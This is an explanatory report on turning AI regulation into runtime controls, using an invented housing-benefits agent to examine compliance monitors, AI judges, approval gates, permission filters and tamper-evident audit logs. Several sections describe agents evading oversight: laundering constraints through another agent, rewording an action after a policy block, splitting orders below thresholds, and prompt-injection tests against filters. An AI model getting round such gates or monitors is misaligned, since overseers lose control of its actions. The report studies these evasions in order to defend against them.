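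| o | The accountable owner | The head of the benefits office |

Other possible decisions are to escalate the matter to a person, to record it without blocking anything, or to rewrite the action.

The third step is to score how well the rule suits enforcement at runtime. Koch uses six criteria:

- **Timing of harm:** the control has to act before the harm happens.
- **Observability:** a computer can see the relevant facts before the action.
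- **Determinacy:** somebody can write the policy as a crisp rule.
- **Judgment:** the rule needs little social or ethical judgment.
- **Reversibility:** mistakes are hard to undo.
- **Evidence:** the office can log the outcome and attribute it to someone.

The signature rule does well on all six. The fourth step assigns the objective to one or more layers: governance (ownership, thresholds and exceptions), design (for example, which tools the agent can reach), runtime, and assurance (audits and incident reviews). Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default. The last step names the evidence and the owner, because auditing a rule requires both.

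Koch tries the method on an invented purchasing agent with five requirements. Sending orders only to approved suppliers and getting human approval for purchases above €5,000 both score high. Limiting the agent to the systems it needs scores high to medium, and being able to trace and replay its actions scores medium to high. The requirement that supplier rankings stay "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low because it is too open-ended to encode safely as a check before the agent acts. Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

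Nobody has yet tested the method on real systems. The criteria have no weights, so two assessors could reach different scores. The low score also covers several demands at once. Software can check that a rejected supplier received reasons and an address for objections, but not whether the ranking is fair. Splitting a duty into parts before scoring it is therefore worthwhile.

### Nine duties in the benefits office

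The table covers nine duties under the Convention, assuming national law already imposes each one on the benefits office.

| Duty (article) | What software can check | What it leaves out | What must fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is used (15) | Every letter and chat carries the notice | Whether tenants see it and understand it | Trying out the wording with tenants |
| Documentation (14) | The log has an entry in every required field | Whether the entries are true, and enough to contest a decision | Audits against the original papers; advice for tenants |
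| Human review (15) | An authorised caseworker opened the file and signed before the letter went out | Whether the caseworker formed a separate view | Enough time, training and authority |
| Privacy (11) | The agent used only listed data for listed purposes | Whether the list is justified; what the agent can infer | A data protection authority |
| Non-discrimination (10) | Gaps between groups in refusals or known errors | The cause, and whether the law accepts it | Investigation; an equality body or court |
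| Effective remedy (14) | The office answered the appeal on time and paid what it owed | Whether the appeal was fair and put things right | An independent appeal body that can order payment |
| Iterative risk management (16) | Reviews happened on schedule; error rates stayed below a limit | Risks that nobody measures; how much risk is acceptable | Managers who must act on the results; outside inspection |
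| Consultation of affected people (16, 19) | Someone recorded a consultation before the launch | Whether the right people took part and it changed anything | Meetings with tenants; published replies |
| The question of a ban (16) | The system refuses a use that the law already bans | Whether to ban a use; banned uses under another name | Government or parliament; inspectors |

In most rows, software can check that a step took place but not whether someone did it well. The ban differs because parliament has already made the difficult decision about what to prohibit, so the rule that blocks the use can be very simple. But the program still has to recognise the use, and it usually relies on the operator's description. If the law bans scoring tenants by their social behaviour, a supplier might sell a "payment reliability index" built from the same data, and a check on the declared purpose would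 let it through.

Several entries also depend on a numerical limit that someone has to set, such as how many days an appeal may take or what error rate should trigger a review. If the law doesn't set the limit, the supplier will probably choose it as a default setting, and the office may never notice that anyone made a choice.

### An experiment with data protection rules

For the privacy row there is experimental evidence. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor called C-Trace, which sits between an agent and its tools. It labels each event with the kinds of personal data involved and the purposes they serve. It then checks four principles from the GDPR:

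- **Consent:** before the agent handles personal data for a purpose that needs consent, the trace must contain a record of consent for that purpose.
- **Purpose limitation:** every purpose must be on a list that the operator declared in advance.
- **Data minimisation:** a tool call may carry only the kinds of data that its purposes need.
- **Erasure:** once someone has asked for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's identifier.

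These are all safety properties in Schneider's sense, because nothing the agent does later can repair a breach. Checking them also requires a memory of earlier events. If a customer types that she agreed yesterday to receive marketing, C-Trace ignores the claim and looks for a consent event from the company's own sign-up system.

Kahani and colleagues tested the C-Trace monitor on four agents, for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank. They ran each agent through 400 conversations designed to provoke violations and 100 legitimate ones. The agents used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and were set up never to refuse a request, so that the results would reflect the monitor alone. Without a monitor, the shop's agent broke the consent rule in all 100 conversations designed to make it do so. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that checks individual messages for personal data, let 98 of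 them through. C-Trace blocked every violation by all four agents and none of the legitimate conversations.

The perfect score is largely a result of the design, which gave the monitor correct labels. When the researchers randomly removed 10 per cent of the data labels, C-Trace missed up to 12 per cent of violations, depending on the agent and the rule. When they removed half, it missed up to 60 per cent. Adding false labels at a 10 per cent rate made it flag up to 16 per cent of ordinary conversations. At that rate the benefits office would needlessly hold up about 1,600 cases a month. The weak point was recognising personal data in free text, not running the rules, which added only about two millionths of a second per event.

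The researchers also checked whether their four rules matched the law. They used gpt-4o-mini to judge 251 conversations that they had counted as violations, giving it the text of the GDPR articles but not their rules. Its verdicts matched theirs in all the erasure cases, 99 per cent of the minimisation cases and 91 per cent of the purpose cases, but only 71 per cent of the consent cases. Kahani and colleagues attribute the lower consent figure to real ambiguity about when consent is necessary. The agents also ran on gpt-4o-mini, so a panel of lawyers would have been a better test.

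C-Trace does not cover impact assessments, breach notifications or an organisation's records of its data processing. These are duties of the organisation as a whole, and a monitor inside a conversation cannot detect whether anyone has carried them out.

### AI models as judges of compliance

If a duty cannot be written as precise rules, an AI model might judge compliance by reading the system's output. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four small models on 49 sample exchanges between a user and an AI system, covering transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation and resistance to hidden instructions. Each model answered four yes-or-no questions about each exchange, such as whether the response's limits were stated where they mattered, and Dussert compared the answers with a prepared key.

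The models agreed with the answer key on between 51.5 and 69.1 per cent of questions, averaged over three question orders. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. Question order greatly affected some models. Microsoft's phi4-mini, the best overall, fell from 77.5 to 52.5 per cent on privacy when the same four questions were reordered. The worst, mistral:7b, scored 51.5 per cent in every order. On a separate set of prompts, its stated reasons nearly always supported the scores it gave, so an official who read them could easily have trusted it.

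Dussert improved the result to 72.6 per cent by giving each topic to the model that had done best on it. That figure is probably too high, because Dussert used the same 49 cases to choose the models and to score them. Each topic had at most ten cases, so the results for any one topic could be off by as much as 30 percentage points.

Dussert chose models that run on a laptop to keep personal data in the building. Much stronger models exist, and an office with good servers could run some of them in-house, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best AI judges can do. Given these results, anyone buying an AI judge could easily test it by shuffling the questions and seeing whether the answers change.

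Dussert would send a case to a person when several AI judges disagree. That seems sensible for borderline cases, but it will miss errors that all the judges share.

### The case for automating compliance

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, think software will have to take over most compliance work. AI systems may contain dozens of models and change constantly, so a human assessment can be out of date by the time it is finished. They propose an "Inspector" that continuously diagnoses breaches of the law and a "Mechanic" that repairs them by editing data, retraining models or amending documents. The cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no breach. Ideally, the repaired system then goes back into use without waiting for a person.

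Marino and Lane are right about scale, since a program can check 10,000 log entries for a missing signature every month, while an official would look at only a handful. But their proposal is a blueprint, and they concede that true grey areas in the law would put its value in doubt. The table contains several such areas. If foreign-born tenants get more wrong refusals, an Inspector might measure the gap correctly, but if a Mechanic retrained the agent to close it, the retraining would also settle what equal treatment means. Someone whom a tenant can challenge should make that decision.

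A related idea is to write law as code from the start. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) argues for doing this where the law allows it, and cites tax software as the clearest success. The inputs to tax software are mostly numbers, and each figure can be traced to a document. Much of a housing-benefit calculation is similar.

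Existing law would still need to be translated into executable rules, and Wiles tested whether GPT-4 could do this. In January 2024 the model translated four English statements, and three of the translations ran without an error message but encoded the wrong rule. One statement said that if a manager must do something, the manager's secretary must write it in the diary. The code never checked whether the person was a manager. GPT-4's output stated that Dave was not a manager and should trigger no duty, but its code still imposed one on his secretary. Wiles noticed this error only while preparing the paper.

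This was a single session with a model that is now very old, and Wiles expects newer ones to translate better. A mistake in a coded rule is still more dangerous than one person's misreading, because it would affect every application the office handles. The tests therefore need to include cases where the right answer is no. In another of the four translations, the code returned yes for every case and still passed three of its four tests.

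### Agents that follow the law themselves

The controls described so far enforce rules from outside the agent. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers also design agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the people the agents work for tell them to. Maas and Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the idea to international agreements. States would deploy agents that follow instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty, which would make the states' promises to each other more credible.

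This approach has an advantage over coded rules because a language model can read a statute and apply words such as "reasonable" to facts that no programmer foresaw. A law-following benefits agent might detect that a manager's instruction to refuse all late applications was unlawful, even if every letter was signed and passed the mail server's check.

Having the agent follow the law would not help much with the 100 wrong refusals, because the agent misreads people's incomes and so treats the refusals as lawful. The office would also still need the mail server's check, because the agent may not follow the law reliably.

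The Convention is also a poor fit for a treaty-following agent because it tells states to adopt measures, and an agent that drafts letters cannot adopt a statute or set up an appeal body. Such an agent would work better with a treaty that contains specific prohibitions, like a ban on agents attacking another state's power grid. Even then, two governments might read the same clause differently, and each would want to know which reading the other's agents had learned.

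### What a coded rule leaves out

Some legal scholars object to coding legal norms at all. Koops and Leenes (2014), in *Privacy Regulation Cannot Be Hardcoded*, argued that data protection law is too complex and its terms too open for engineers to build it into systems as fixed rules. They thought a duty of "privacy by design" should aim mainly at the mindset of the people who build and run the systems. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, adds that code fixes the interpretation its programmers had when they wrote it, whereas people can reinterpret a written norm when circumstances change and argue about it in court.

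The 28-day rule for appeals shows the problem. Suppose a tenant appeals, her landlord evicts her on day 20 because the rent is unpaid, and the office grants her appeal on day 27. The monitor still records that the office met its duty. If managers judge the office by that record, they have no reason to prioritise urgent appeals. Koch recognises this danger and recommends checking whether a control has reduced a broad requirement to a misleading shortcut.

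However, officials have long narrowed the law too, through checklists and internal guidance that caseworkers apply unevenly and claimants rarely see. A coded rule at least applies to everyone in the same way, and the office can publish it. The objection is therefore strongest where passing the check settles the legal question. If the statute still requires an effective remedy and sets 28 days only as an outer limit, the evicted tenant can argue in court that an answer on day 27 came too late.

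## How does an approval gate work, and what does it guarantee?

An approval gate enforces the rule that no refusal goes out without a caseworker's signature by separating the agent's request to act from the act itself. How well it protects tenants depends largely on where it is placed and which letters a person has to read.

### One letter's path through the gate

To send a letter, the language model inside the benefits agent must write a structured request, known as a tool call, which ordinary software then carries out. The gate intercepts the request before it reaches that software. If the request is to send a refusal, the gate receives the type of action, the tenant's reference number and the full text of the letter, and nothing reaches the mail server yet.

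The gate checks the request against its rules, and each rule returns one of three answers: allow, deny, or escalate to a person. Several rules can apply to the same request and give different answers. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) resolves such conflicts with a fixed order, in which denial overrides escalation and escalation overrides permission. An action that no rule covers goes to a person. When denials lost their priority, the gate wrongly allowed 21 per cent of the simulated cases, compared with none when they had it.

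At the benefits office, the gate holds every refusal letter the agent drafts and puts it in a caseworker's queue while the agent moves on to other applications. The caseworker can approve, reject or change the letter. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents at runtime, checks a changed action against the rules again before it can run. Without that second check, a caseworker who pasted in a paragraph from another tenant's file could send a letter that breaks a privacy rule the agent's draft had satisfied.

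To approve the letter, the caseworker signs a fingerprint of it with a key that the agent does not hold. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The mail server recomputes the fingerprint and sends the letter only if the result matches the signed fingerprint.

If nobody answers in time, the letter does not go out. Besanson treats this default as essential, because a gate that let actions through whenever its approvers were busy would fail when the load was highest. This default is right for sending letters, but it leaves the tenant with neither the money nor a decision she can appeal. A refusal whose approval request expires should therefore go to a supervisor instead of dropping out of the queue.

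### From Article 14 to a running check

Besanson traces one duty from the legal text to the software that implements it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use and can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Besanson's example is a company's purchasing agent, but the benefits office could implement the duty the same way.

| Stage | Purchasing agent | Benefits agent |
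|---|---|---|
| Working interpretation of Article 14 | A manager decides on every order of €50,000 or more | A caseworker decides on every refusal |
| Test that the gate runs | The tool creates a purchase order and the amount is at least €50,000 | The action would end a claim without payment |
| Response | Hold the order for up to 600 seconds, then deny it | Hold the action for up to three working days, then pass it to a supervisor |

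In Besanson's notation, the purchasing test is

φ(s, a, t) = [tool(a) = create purchase order] ∧ [amount(a) ≥ 50,000]

where s is the state of the system, a is the proposed action and t is the time. A computer can evaluate this from the request alone. Besanson stores the test with its legal source, its type, the point where it runs and the response, so that an auditor can trace a blocked order back to Article 14.

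Most of the legal difficulty is in the working interpretation, because Article 14 mentions neither €50,000 nor 600 seconds. The company chooses both figures with its lawyers. A gate also covers only part of the article. It lets people disregard an output before it takes effect, but reversing a letter already sent requires a different control. For access to essential services, Besanson suggests escalating refusals and blocking any action that lacks a reason the person could contest, both of which would suit the benefits office.

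The time limit has to match the staffing, and Besanson models the approvers as a queue. If λ cases arrive each hour and each of c caseworkers can check μ cases an hour, the average wait is

W = P / (cμ − λ)

where P is the probability that a new case has to wait at all. As λ approaches cμ, the wait grows without limit. Suppose the 2,000 refusals arrive at random over 120 working hours and a check takes ten minutes on average. Two caseworkers could never keep up. With three, the average wait would be about 39 minutes, and most letters would miss a limit of 600 seconds. A fourth caseworker would cut the average to between three and four minutes.

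### What the guarantee depends on

The mail server's check achieves little if the agent can also send refusals through the tenants' web portal or a printing contractor, so every route for sending a refusal has to pass through a gate. An instruction in the prompt is not a gate, and neither is a shared rules file, which *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, describes as "a prompt the team writes once and every agent reads". Besanson ranks checks in the code around the agent above prompts, but an agent may find a way around those checks too. Checks inside the tool are stronger, and the strongest run outside the agent's process, as the mail server's does.

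An agent can also get around a restriction by delegating to another agent. For example, if the benefits agent may not send refusal letters, it could ask a correspondence agent without that rule to send one. Besanson calls this "constraint laundering". The remedy is for the second agent to inherit the first one's rules and to use only permissions that every agent in the chain holds.

An approval must also fit one exact action. *SUDP* (2026) describes a protocol where the user signs a grant that is cryptographically bound to a single operation, and the system accepts that grant only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this may not be enough. Suppose a person approves a $500 transfer and it goes through, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent requests the transfer again, the system issues a fresh single-use token for the same approval, and the money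 moves twice. In 10,152 runs with unclear outcomes, agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8 per cent of the time, rising to 58 per cent when the confirmation was lost.

Their solution is a permanent record of what the person approved and how many times it may happen. If that number is b, the record enforces

N(effects) ≤ N(actions let through) ≤ N(permissions issued) ≤ b

The first inequality holds only if the receiving system recognises a repeated request and ignores it. If the printing contractor's system cannot do this, a tenant could receive the same letter twice on one approval. The gate also has to recognise the same action in different wording. In tests on pairs of equivalent requests, it failed to match 13.9 per cent until Xu and colleagues wrote comparison rules for each tool, which cut the figure to 0.9 per cent.

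An agent can approve its own actions if it can edit the gate's rules or control the facts those rules rely on. Xu and colleagues deliberately put read-only labels on tools that change things. Unsafe actions then got through in 97 per cent of 9,584 security tests, compared with none when the labels were correct. In the benefits office, an administrator could cause the same failure by accidentally mislabelling a new tool when registering it.

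### The exact guarantee

When these conditions hold, the gate guarantees that no action of this class takes effect by this route without an approval. In the benefits office example, the mail server sends no refusal letter unless an authorised caseworker has signed that exact letter.

The guarantee does not make the refusal lawful or show that the caseworker read the letter. If caseworkers sign all 2,000 refusals, 100 tenants still receive wrong decisions even though the gate worked every time.

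Real gates also fail sometimes. Besanson simulated batches of 1,000 purchase orders. A system that checked orders only afterwards placed about 27 large orders without approval, while a perfect gate stopped all of them. When the rule failed to recognise 10 per cent of large orders and the gate broke down 5 per cent of the time, 3.7 got through. Simple multiplication gives nearly the same answer (27 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.9), so the simulation adds little evidence about real purchasing. The calculation is still useful for planning. A gate that missed 1 per cent of refusals would let about 20 letters a month go out unsigned, and on average one of them would be wrong.

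### Which letters should a person approve?

The office can require approval for every refusal or only for some. The table assumes that half the refusals exceed the threshold amount and that errors are equally common above and below it. It also assumes a filter that flags 90 per cent of wrong refusals and 10 per cent of correct ones.

| What needs approval | Refusals a caseworker reads each month | Wrong refusals that nobody reads |
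|---|---|---|
| Every refusal | 2,000 | 0 |
| Refusals above a set amount | 1,000 | 50 |
| Refusals that a filter flags as risky | 280 | 10 |
| One plan for the whole month | 0 | 100 |
| Every refusal, by two people | 2,000, each read twice | 0 |

The filter sends 90 wrong refusals and 190 correct ones to a caseworker, and the other 10 wrong ones go out unread. Almost a third of the flagged refusals are wrong, compared with one in twenty of all refusals. At ten minutes each, reviewing only the flagged refusals takes 47 hours a month, compared with 333 hours for reviewing them all.

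Tenants are better off with the filter only if caseworkers catch a larger share of the errors when they have fewer letters to read. If they catch a share c of the errors when they read everything, they stop 100c wrong refusals. If they catch a share c′ of the errors among flagged letters, they stop 90c′. To stop more wrong refusals with the filter, they therefore need c′ to be more than about 1.11 times c. Caseworkers who would find half the errors when reading all the letters must find at least 56 per cent of those in the flagged letters. That seems achievable with more time per letter, but the office should test it before relying on it.

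A threshold is simpler to write and check. In Koch's invented example, a purchasing agent needs approval above €5,000, and Koch would keep an approval token, the requester's identity and the time as evidence. Thresholds work well when harm grows with the amount, which is only roughly true of housing benefit. A tenant who is already behind with the rent could lose her flat over a wrong refusal of €80 a month. An agent, or the person instructing it, could also split a large order into two that each fall below the limit.

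Approving a whole plan suits decisions that affect every letter, such as how the agent should treat irregular earnings. People also seem to examine plans more closely. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's report on its own coding agent, found that users rejected 39 per cent of proposed plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users may reject plans more often partly because plans contain more to disagree with. However, a caseworker who approves a plan has not approved the 2,000 letters that the agent has yet to write.

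Two approvers help most when they work independently. If each independently missed 30 per cent of wrong refusals, both would miss only 9 per cent, but a second caseworker who can see the first one's signature may not look as hard. Requiring two signatures protects more reliably against one bribed official or stolen password than against missed errors. Besanson would require all the named approvers to agree unless the rules expressly say that one is enough. This is sensible because an office could otherwise believe that two people had to approve each decision when only one did.

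### How well do action filters work?

The 90 per cent filter is hypothetical, and most published measurements come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that decides in the user's place which commands may run. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged items. The filter reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. Read-only actions and edits inside the project skip the filter, partly because programmers can review those edits later.

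*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the filters in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on routine jobs such as deleting old files. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared small models that score each action against a list of written rules. Beno's company makes a gate of this kind. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compared their fixed rules with the decisions of two people on 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law.

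| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Acceptable actions held up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use by its staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, limits not stated | 54–93% | 10–37% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 8–26% | 2–3% |
| Beno, the model Jev 1.14 with one-sentence rules | 10.7% | 30.6% of 252 |
| Beno, the same model with examples added to the rules | 1.8% | 4.8% of 252 |
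| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, fixed rules | 0 of 70 | 30 of 80 |

Claude Code's results in the first two rows differ widely, probably because the mistakes were of different kinds. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, the forbidden actions looked ordinary. A user might ask the agent to delete old files, meaning only her own, and the agent would delete a colleague's as well. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that neither the user's request nor the tools' output had mentioned, so the filter had little basis for blocking them. Filters do better when the danger is visible in the command itself. In a later study by Anthropic, its filter blocked 89 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, most of which paid testers had approved.

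Wrong refusals are more like the misdirected deletions, because the letter looks the same whether the income figure is right or wrong. To tell the difference, a filter needs the payslips and the rules on irregular earnings. If the office's filter performed as Codex's did without stated limits, catching 7 per cent of bad actions and flagging 10 per cent of good ones, it would send caseworkers 197 letters, of which 7 were wrong. Caseworkers would find at least as many wrong letters by picking 197 at random.

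Telling the filter what the agent was allowed to touch helped far more than using a better model. One such statement cut misses and false alarms in all three products, while a stronger model from the same company did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. However, Yang and colleagues took these statements from the answer key, and an office would have to work out its own. Even with the limits stated, Codex's filter approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, because it also rated them as only medium risk. The gate's rules should therefore block actions that lack authority, whatever their risk rating.

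Long rule lists increase the chance of false alarms. Beno's gate checked 23 rules on each action. If each rule had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, about 21 per cent of harmless actions would trigger at least one false alarm. False alarms also depend on how a gate's classifier was trained. *Parallax* (2026) reports a gate that blocked none of 50 legitimate actions at its default setting and 18 at its strictest. Fourteen of those 18 blocks came from a classifier that had been trained to recognise malicious text and mistook ordinary agent actions for it.

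Besanson advises against using a language model as the check, because it is slow and unpredictable. The results from Mohsenzadegan and colleagues do not clearly support this advice. Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, made the same decision as the two people in 97 per cent of the cases, compared with 80 per cent for the fixed rules, and neither approved anything the people wanted held. The fixed rules were probably just too strict, since two other rule engines with equivalent policies also sent 30 acceptable cases to review. These cases did not test whether an attacker could fool Gemma.

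Tests with attackers can also be hard to interpret. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts to plant malicious instructions failed against each of three Claude models with the filter on. But on average only 0.09 per cent succeeded against its latest models without the filter, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

The software adds little delay. Fixed rules took about 10 milliseconds, Jev 120 milliseconds and Gemma 1.3 seconds, all negligible compared with a caseworker's ten-minute check. Unfinished work can be a bigger problem. In 100 tasks under attack, the agents tested by Xu and colleagues safely finished 9 when the gate gave no structured feedback, 37 when it gave structured reasons for its refusals, and 55 when those reasons also guided a new plan. Claude Code's filter also returns a reason, but it hands over to the user after three refusals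 in a row or 20 in a session. This limits how long an agent can keep trying variations until one gets through.

### When permitted steps add up to harm

Suppose the benefits agent asks a tenant for another payslip, sets a five-day deadline, and closes her application when she does not reply. The office allows each of these steps, and none of them is a refusal letter. A gate triggered only by refusal letters would therefore let the agent close the application without a signature, and the tenant would get no help with her rent. To prevent this, the gate has to cover any action that would end a claim without payment. It could then hold the closure and show the caseworker how short the deadline was.

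Limits on running totals need their own rule. The simulated purchasing agent had a €50,000 limit on single orders and another limit on spending over any 24 hours. When the gate checked orders one at a time, spending exceeded the 24-hour limit about 937 times in 1,000 orders. Slowing later purchases once the total passed the limit cut this to 99, and Besanson notes that any system that responds the same way should do about as well. The benefits office could hold all closures when a week's total rose well above normal and ask a manager to look for a cause.

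Circumstances can also change after a person approves an action. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested controls on simulated robots, which intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions across 1,000 trials. Several simpler methods that checked only beforehand did equally well, but they detected none of the violations that arose during an approved action, while continuous monitoring detected 61 per cent of them.

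A letter can go out of date in the same way. If a caseworker signs a refusal on Monday for posting on Thursday, and the tenant's new payslip arrives on Tuesday, the letter still matches its fingerprint, so the mail server sends it. The office could prevent this by making the approval lapse whenever someone adds a document to the file.

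## How does an audit log work, and what does it prove?

An approval gate can hold back a letter, but once the letter has gone out, people need evidence of how the decision was made, which an audit log is meant to provide. If a caseworker signed a refusal on the day the tenant's new payslip arrived, only a record with reliable times can show which came first. Cryptography can make it very hard to change a log unnoticed, but an unchanged log may still be incomplete, false or useless to the tenant.

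### What an entry needs to contain

Take an invented refusal from the benefits office. The tenant earned €900 in December, €2,100 in January and €900 in February. The income limit is €1,500 a month, and the office averages irregular earnings over three months. Her average is €1,300, so she qualifies, but the agent used the January figure alone. A useful record of her case would look like this:

| Field | Content |
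|---|---|
| Time | 4 March 2027, 10:42 |
| Actor | Benefits agent, software version 3.2 |
| Delegated authority | May draft decisions and ask to send refusals; permission given by the head of the benefits office |
| Input | Application 20731; payslips for December to February; income figure used: €2,100 (January) |
| Proposed action | Send a refusal letter with a stated fingerprint |
| Rule applied | Income limit of €1,500 a month; every refusal needs a caseworker's signature |
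| Decision | Escalate to a caseworker |
| Human reviewer | Caseworker 14 opened the file at 14:05 and signed at 14:15 |
| Result | The mail server sent the letter at 14:16 |

A caseworker handling her appeal could find the mistake in a minute, because the record contains the figure the agent used and identifies the payslips. If it contained only "income check failed", the caseworker would have to repeat the whole assessment.

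The delegated authority field records the permission the agent was acting under and who gave it. It matters most when agents pass work to each other. If the benefits agent passes the letter to a correspondence agent to send, the record should include both agents and the official who set up the arrangement.

The software would write several entries for this case, because changing an entry later would break the protections against tampering. It would add one when the agent asked to send the letter, another when the caseworker opened the file, and so on, all with the same case number. It would also need to record failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends an email with a person's approval. This looks unremarkable unless the log also shows that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and the agent had reworded it.

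### From a hash to a tree

The fingerprint that the mail server checks is a cryptographic hash, a code of fixed length (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). Nobody has found a practical way to produce two different texts with the same code.

Storing a hash next to each entry would not protect the log, because an administrator who changed an entry could replace its hash as well. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous hash in each new one:

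C(i) = H(C(i − 1) ‖ X(i))

Here X(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If someone changes entry 500, C(500) changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who has kept only the latest hash can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log.

Checking one entry in a chained log takes a lot of data because the auditor has to recompute every link from that entry to the end of the chain. According to Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, a chain might need 800 MB to prove that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events. Their design needed about 3 KB for the same proof.

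It builds on the Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. With eight entries the tree looks like this, where h34, for example, is the hash that covers entries 3 and 4:

```
                 root
               /      \
          h1234        h5678
          /   \        /   \
        h12   h34    h56   h78
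        / \   / \    / \   / \
       h1 h2 h3 h4  h5 h6 h7 h8
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with h4 to get h34. The auditor then combines h34 with h12 to get h1234, and h1234 with h5678 to get a root. If this root matches the one the auditor already holds, entry 3 is in the log exactly as shown. This is called an inclusion proof.

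Each extra level doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2 to the power of 20) needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A hash chain of the same length would need about half a million hashes on average, or 17 MB. At about nine entries a case, the benefits office would write roughly a million entries a year. Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged and signed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could have handled the office's whole year in about ten minutes.

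The root changes whenever the log grows, so the auditor also needs a consistency proof, which shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had four entries, h1234. Now that the log has eight, the operator sends h5678, and the auditor combines it with h1234 and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had changed or removed any of the first four entries, the two would not match.

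Most consistency proofs need more than one hash. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, gives an upper limit of ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of n entries. A proof for the benefits office's log of about a million entries therefore needs at most 21 hashes.

### Why somebody else must hold the root

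These proofs offer little protection if the benefits office has the only copy of the root. The office could change the tenant's entry, recompute the 20 hashes above it and present the new root as the original, and every proof it then issued would pass. A regulator, an ombudsman or a court registry could expose the change if it had kept a copy of the earlier root. Storing these copies would take only 32 bytes a day.

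The outside body also has to check the log against the roots it holds. Crosby and Wallach treat the log's operator as completely untrusted and rely on auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, to demand proofs regularly. If an operator knows that nobody will check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries that only that root protects without being caught. An inspectorate that files the office's daily roots but never asks for a proof would therefore provide little protection.

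A dishonest operator could also keep two logs. The office might show the regulator a version in which a caseworker signed the refusal, and show the tenant's lawyer another in which nobody did. Each version would pass its own checks. Laurie and colleagues warn that their auditing methods do not prevent this. To guard against it, the people who receive roots can compare them, or the operator can publish each root where everyone can see it. Crosby and Wallach mention newspapers as one possible place.

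Entries written since the last published root are unprotected. If the office sends its root to the regulator at midnight, an administrator can rewrite the afternoon's entries until then. Publishing a root every hour would shorten this period. The office could also print the current root on each refusal letter, so that 2,000 tenants a month would hold a copy the office could not take back.

Adding hashes after a complaint arrives is too late. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log can protect it from later changes but cannot show that nobody changed it earlier.

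### Four claims about one entry

A lawyer who relies on the tenant's entry might be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence: that nobody altered the entry, that nothing is missing from the log, that the entry was true when the software wrote it, or that it explains the refusal.

The claim that cryptography can secure is that nobody altered the entry. If the entry has a valid inclusion proof and an independent body has held the root since that day, the lawyer can be confident that the text has not changed since.

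Hashes alone cannot prove that a log is complete, because they reveal when an entry has been removed but not when an event was never recorded. One remedy is to block any action that has not been logged. Laurie and colleagues describe a similar aim for websites, where browsers would eventually reject any certificate that does not appear in a log. The benefits office's mail server could refuse to send a letter without proof that the log contains an entry for it.

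The office can also compare the log with records that other people keep. If the postal company charged for 2,000 refusal letters and the log shows 1,990, ten entries are missing from the log. Neither method would catch an official who tells a tenant over the phone not to bother applying.

A missing entry can also be ambiguous. If the log does not show that a caseworker opened the payslips, either nobody opened them or the software does not record such events. Nian and colleagues suggest that telling the two apart may require explicit markers for the start and end of each stage.

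An audit log does not prove that an entry was true when it was written, because a hash protects a false entry just as well as a true one. If the agent misreads a payslip of €900 as €1,900, the log will preserve the wrong figure. People can also enter false information on purpose, as ships' officers have done in compulsory records of oil discharges.

The office can reduce this risk by having the system that handles each action log it, so that the document store records which payslips the agent opened and the mail server records what the agent sent. An agent that writes its own log could leave things out or describe them wrongly. The office could also store a hash of each payslip. An auditor could then confirm that the document on file is the one the agent received, and read the true figure from it.

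The tenant's log entry only partly explains the refusal. It shows that the agent compared €2,100 with the €1,500 limit, but not why it failed to average her earnings. This may not matter for an appeal, since the caseworker can redo the calculation. It matters more where the decision depends on judgment, for example about whether a tenant gave up her previous home voluntarily.

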